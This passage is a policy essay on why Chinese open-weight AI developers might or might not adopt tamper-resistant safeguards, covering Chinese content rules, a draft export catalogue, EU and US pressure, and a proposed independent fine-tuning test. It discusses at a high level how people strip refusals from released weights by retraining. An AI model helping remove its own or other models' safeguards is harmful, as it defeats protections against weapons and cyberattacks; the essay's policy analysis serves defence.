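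How much useful capability a model loses to tamper resistance depends heavily on the subject. Zhipu and Moonshot sell their models largely as programming tools, and some of what a model learns from exploits also helps it find bugs. But few of their customers need detailed instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible. A company that sells to drug developers would lose more, but it could offer a separate, closed model to vetted customers.

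The demand from customers who fine-tune is harder to value, because people who download weights pay the developer nothing. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to Webster, developers gain attention that attracts investors and staff, and Chinese cloud services may also gain business. Chinese companies are also short of chips and struggle to serve every user while training the next model, so it helps them when users run the weights on their own hardware.

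A developer therefore has good reason to prefer safeguards that keep its models easy to adapt. Filtering does not make a model harder to train on contracts or customer emails. A method that made the weights resist retraining in general would drive away the customers who chose open weights in order to retrain them.

### What Chinese regulators reward

Under the Interim Measures, regulators can suspend Moonshot's chatbot if it promotes separatism. But the Measures give regulators no obvious grounds to punish Moonshot if a criminal abroad retrains a downloaded copy of its Kimi model and uses it to attack a hospital. The content rules therefore give developers a reason to add filters and refusals to their services in China, but not to limit what strangers abroad do with their weights.

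The state could at least have asked for political controls that are hard to remove. Companies have openly stripped the existing controls from R1 and several Qwen models, and people in China can download the results. Webster doubts that this worries officials much. Someone who used an uncensored model to organise dissent would still have to reach people through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. If that is right, regulators can tolerate refusals that are easy to remove, because they have other ways to control political speech. They have no comparable system for stopping a cyberattack launched from another country.

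A newer government project goes somewhat further than the filing standard. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts in July to build a safety benchmark. The centre said existing frameworks don't meet complex safety needs. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will use both automated stress tests, including jailbreaks, and human review.

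The benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same number as the filing standard. If the ministry has borrowed that standard's list, the benchmark will have no item for weapons or hacking. "Robustness" could include resistance to retraining, but the only attacks Chen mentions are jailbreaks. If officials later make a good score a condition of filing or of government contracts, developers will have a reason to train refusals that resist jailbreaks, but not refusals that resist retraining.

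### The draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to it in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. The public had until 15 November to comment.

The announcement leaves the technical thresholds to an annex. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a large model needs an export licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

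- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The compute threshold is high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the limit. More models will probably meet the size or ranking criteria. According to 荣, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro falls below that at 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

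Meeting a threshold makes little difference to a developer that wants to publish its weights. The commerce ministry, in published answers to reporters, promises automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology, granted almost as soon as the company files. Technology already in the public domain stays outside the controls. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that the draft exempts past open releases and gives future ones automatic licences.

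Suppose Moonshot finishes a model with 3 trillion parameters. Its treatment under the draft would depend on how the model reaches foreigners.

| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app or API | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |
| Installs a private copy on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
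| Installs a private copy on a foreign bank's servers | Ordinary licence application |

This is backwards as a way of preventing misuse, because the bank is a known customer that signs a contract, while a public release reaches everybody, including criminals. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese ownership. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta before the Chinese government blocked the deal.

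One part of the draft does concern misuse. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require licences for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The commerce ministry says non-state actors could use the banned technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside Zhipu's downloadable model. Zhipu promotes the model for cyber defence, which depends on finding vulnerabilities.

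It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write good malware. If it would, publishing one could be an illegal export, and cutting hacking data would protect a developer from a penalty. That risk might have contributed to the cuts at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba. Officials started preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. But no public evidence connects the cuts to the draft, and the year's hacking incidents are enough to explain them.

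Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. Announcement No. 48 mainly requires details of the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. It doesn't mention safety tests. The form suits a sale to one buyer much better than an upload to Hugging Face, because an upload has no particular recipient.

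Registration doesn't seem to have delayed anyone. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies completed registration within days of the announcement, and 玉渊谭天 adds that they then published models openly and licensed them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the size threshold, about three weeks after the announcement.

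The catalogue still brings China closer to a release licence than anything in the content rules does. It sets thresholds for individual models, treats publishing weights as an export, and gives one ministry the power to approve it. To turn this into the licence in the invented example, officials would have to make the automatic licence depend on a test of altered weights. They would also need a threshold based on danger, since a small model trained on hazardous biology papers could fall below all three current thresholds.

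### Pressure from Europe and the United States

The strongest legal pressure for durable safeguards comes from the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Chinese threshold. The invented 50-billion-parameter example would exceed that. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

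The EU's voluntary code of practice, which is one way for developers to show that they comply, calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Developers are also expected to take into account how they release the model. An open-weight developer that followed the code seriously would have to test its safeguards by retraining its own model as an attacker would. No Chinese company was among the code's first signatories in August 2025.

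Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with turnover below €500 million is €15 million. A start-up that saw a 10% chance of that fine would face an expected cost of €1.5 million, far too little to justify the expensive safeguard in the invented example. Losing European customers would matter more. But a developer can avoid much of the problem by excluding Europe from its licence, as Tencent did with several of its earlier Hunyuan models, and people in Europe can still find copies.

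American pressure is stronger in tone but gives developers less reason to change their models. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives, according to The Record. Such a ban would apply whether or not a model's safeguards survived retraining, so tamper resistance would not help a Chinese developer keep those customers. A ban could even weaken the incentive to adopt it by driving away the cautious customers most likely to care about safeguards.

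If American agencies and infrastructure companies were allowed to use any open model that passed an independent test on altered weights, Moonshot would have something to gain from passing. American politicians probably won't adopt such a rule, because their objections include espionage and dependence on China, which such a test wouldn't settle.

### Will Beijing restrict the strongest weights?

In the summer of 2026, several analysts expected China to restrict exports of its AI models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that the commerce ministry had led since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China, a policy research firm, said on its podcast in July that Beijing was moving to limit the spread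 of open models abroad while Washington was moving to restrict their entry into the US.

Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, says that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, China may decide that they are too dangerous to release (quoted in Shen, 2026). Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected American organisations.

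People who expect openness to win point to its political value. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece in a state newspaper, concedes that open weights could be misused, but argues that they let developers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America adapt models to their own languages cheaply. It quotes Xi Jinping's July speech, which called for encouraging "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

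Webster thinks this line is less conclusive than it seems. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed, and the same speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. The government could stop companies from publishing weights, so it evidently judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster finds it entirely plausible that a cyber threat to China's own interests could change that judgment.

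So far, the October draft supports the optimists about openness, because the ministry chose something close to the lightest option available for open releases. It could still tighten the terms later without building a new system. A serious attack on Chinese hospitals or banks using a Chinese open model would probably change policy more than any evaluation. The quickest response to such an attack would be to keep the strongest weights closed, since a licence based on durable safeguards requires tests that regulators don't yet have. Beijing could therefore reduce tampering by restricting releases, without giving developers any reason to learn how to prevent it.

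The developers argue that open weights help defenders, a point Tencent's Yao based on the Hugging Face break-in. Defenders with private logs also need a model they can run on their own machines. This is a strong case for leaving a good deal of cybersecurity knowledge in open models. It barely applies to nerve agents or pathogens, because hardly any defender needs a downloadable model that can help make them.

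玉渊谭天 makes a related argument on the state's side. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for danger takes far fewer, so open weights let many more researchers and government bodies find problems and build safety tools. That is true, and it also means the government can't cite a shortage of chips as a reason not to test each large model by retraining it for a few days before licensing its release.

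### What self-interest could produce, and what would need a rule

Developers could adopt several measures voluntarily. The best candidate is removing material on biological and chemical weapons from pre-training data, because it costs little, annoys few customers and gives the company something to show regulators in Beijing and Brussels. Testing a model with its filters off is also cheap. Offering the model as a hosted service for a few weeks before publishing the weights is cheap too, and it brings in revenue. A company could also keep its flagship model closed without any safety motive if it expects to earn more that way, which may be part of why Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max.

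Self-interest could also lead a developer to retrain its own model privately, as an attacker would, to learn how easily the safeguards can be removed. But without a requirement that covers every developer, keeping the result private is the better commercial choice. A company that reported that its model stopped refusing anything after an hour of fine-tuning would attract bad press, while a competitor that never ran the test would look safer.

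Deep cuts to hacking knowledge probably require a rule too. The autumn cuts show that companies will remove some of it voluntarily, but they have less incentive once the cuts start to hurt programming ability. If Moonshot removed enough to make Kimi noticeably worse at finding bugs, customers could quickly switch to Zhipu. A rule covering all Chinese developers would remove the fear of losing customers to Chinese competitors, though customers could still switch to American and European open models. A rule is probably also needed to make developers hold back a finished model whose safeguards fail under retraining when a competitor is about to publish one of similar ability.

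Such a rule would have to specify the attacker, because "safeguards must resist tampering" is too vague to enforce. A workable version might give an independent team the final weights, $50,000 of computing power, two weeks and any public training material it can find to try to remove the safeguards. If the altered model gave substantially more help with a weapon or a cyberattack than models already available for download, the developer couldn't publish the original. The team would have to measure how much the altered model helps instead of counting refusals.

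The budget would need to rise as computing gets cheaper, and regulators would need to decide which older models to use for comparison. If they included every model still on the internet, the rule would only get looser, as with DeepSeek's tiers. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would avoid this, but it could force developers to withhold models no more dangerous than existing ones.
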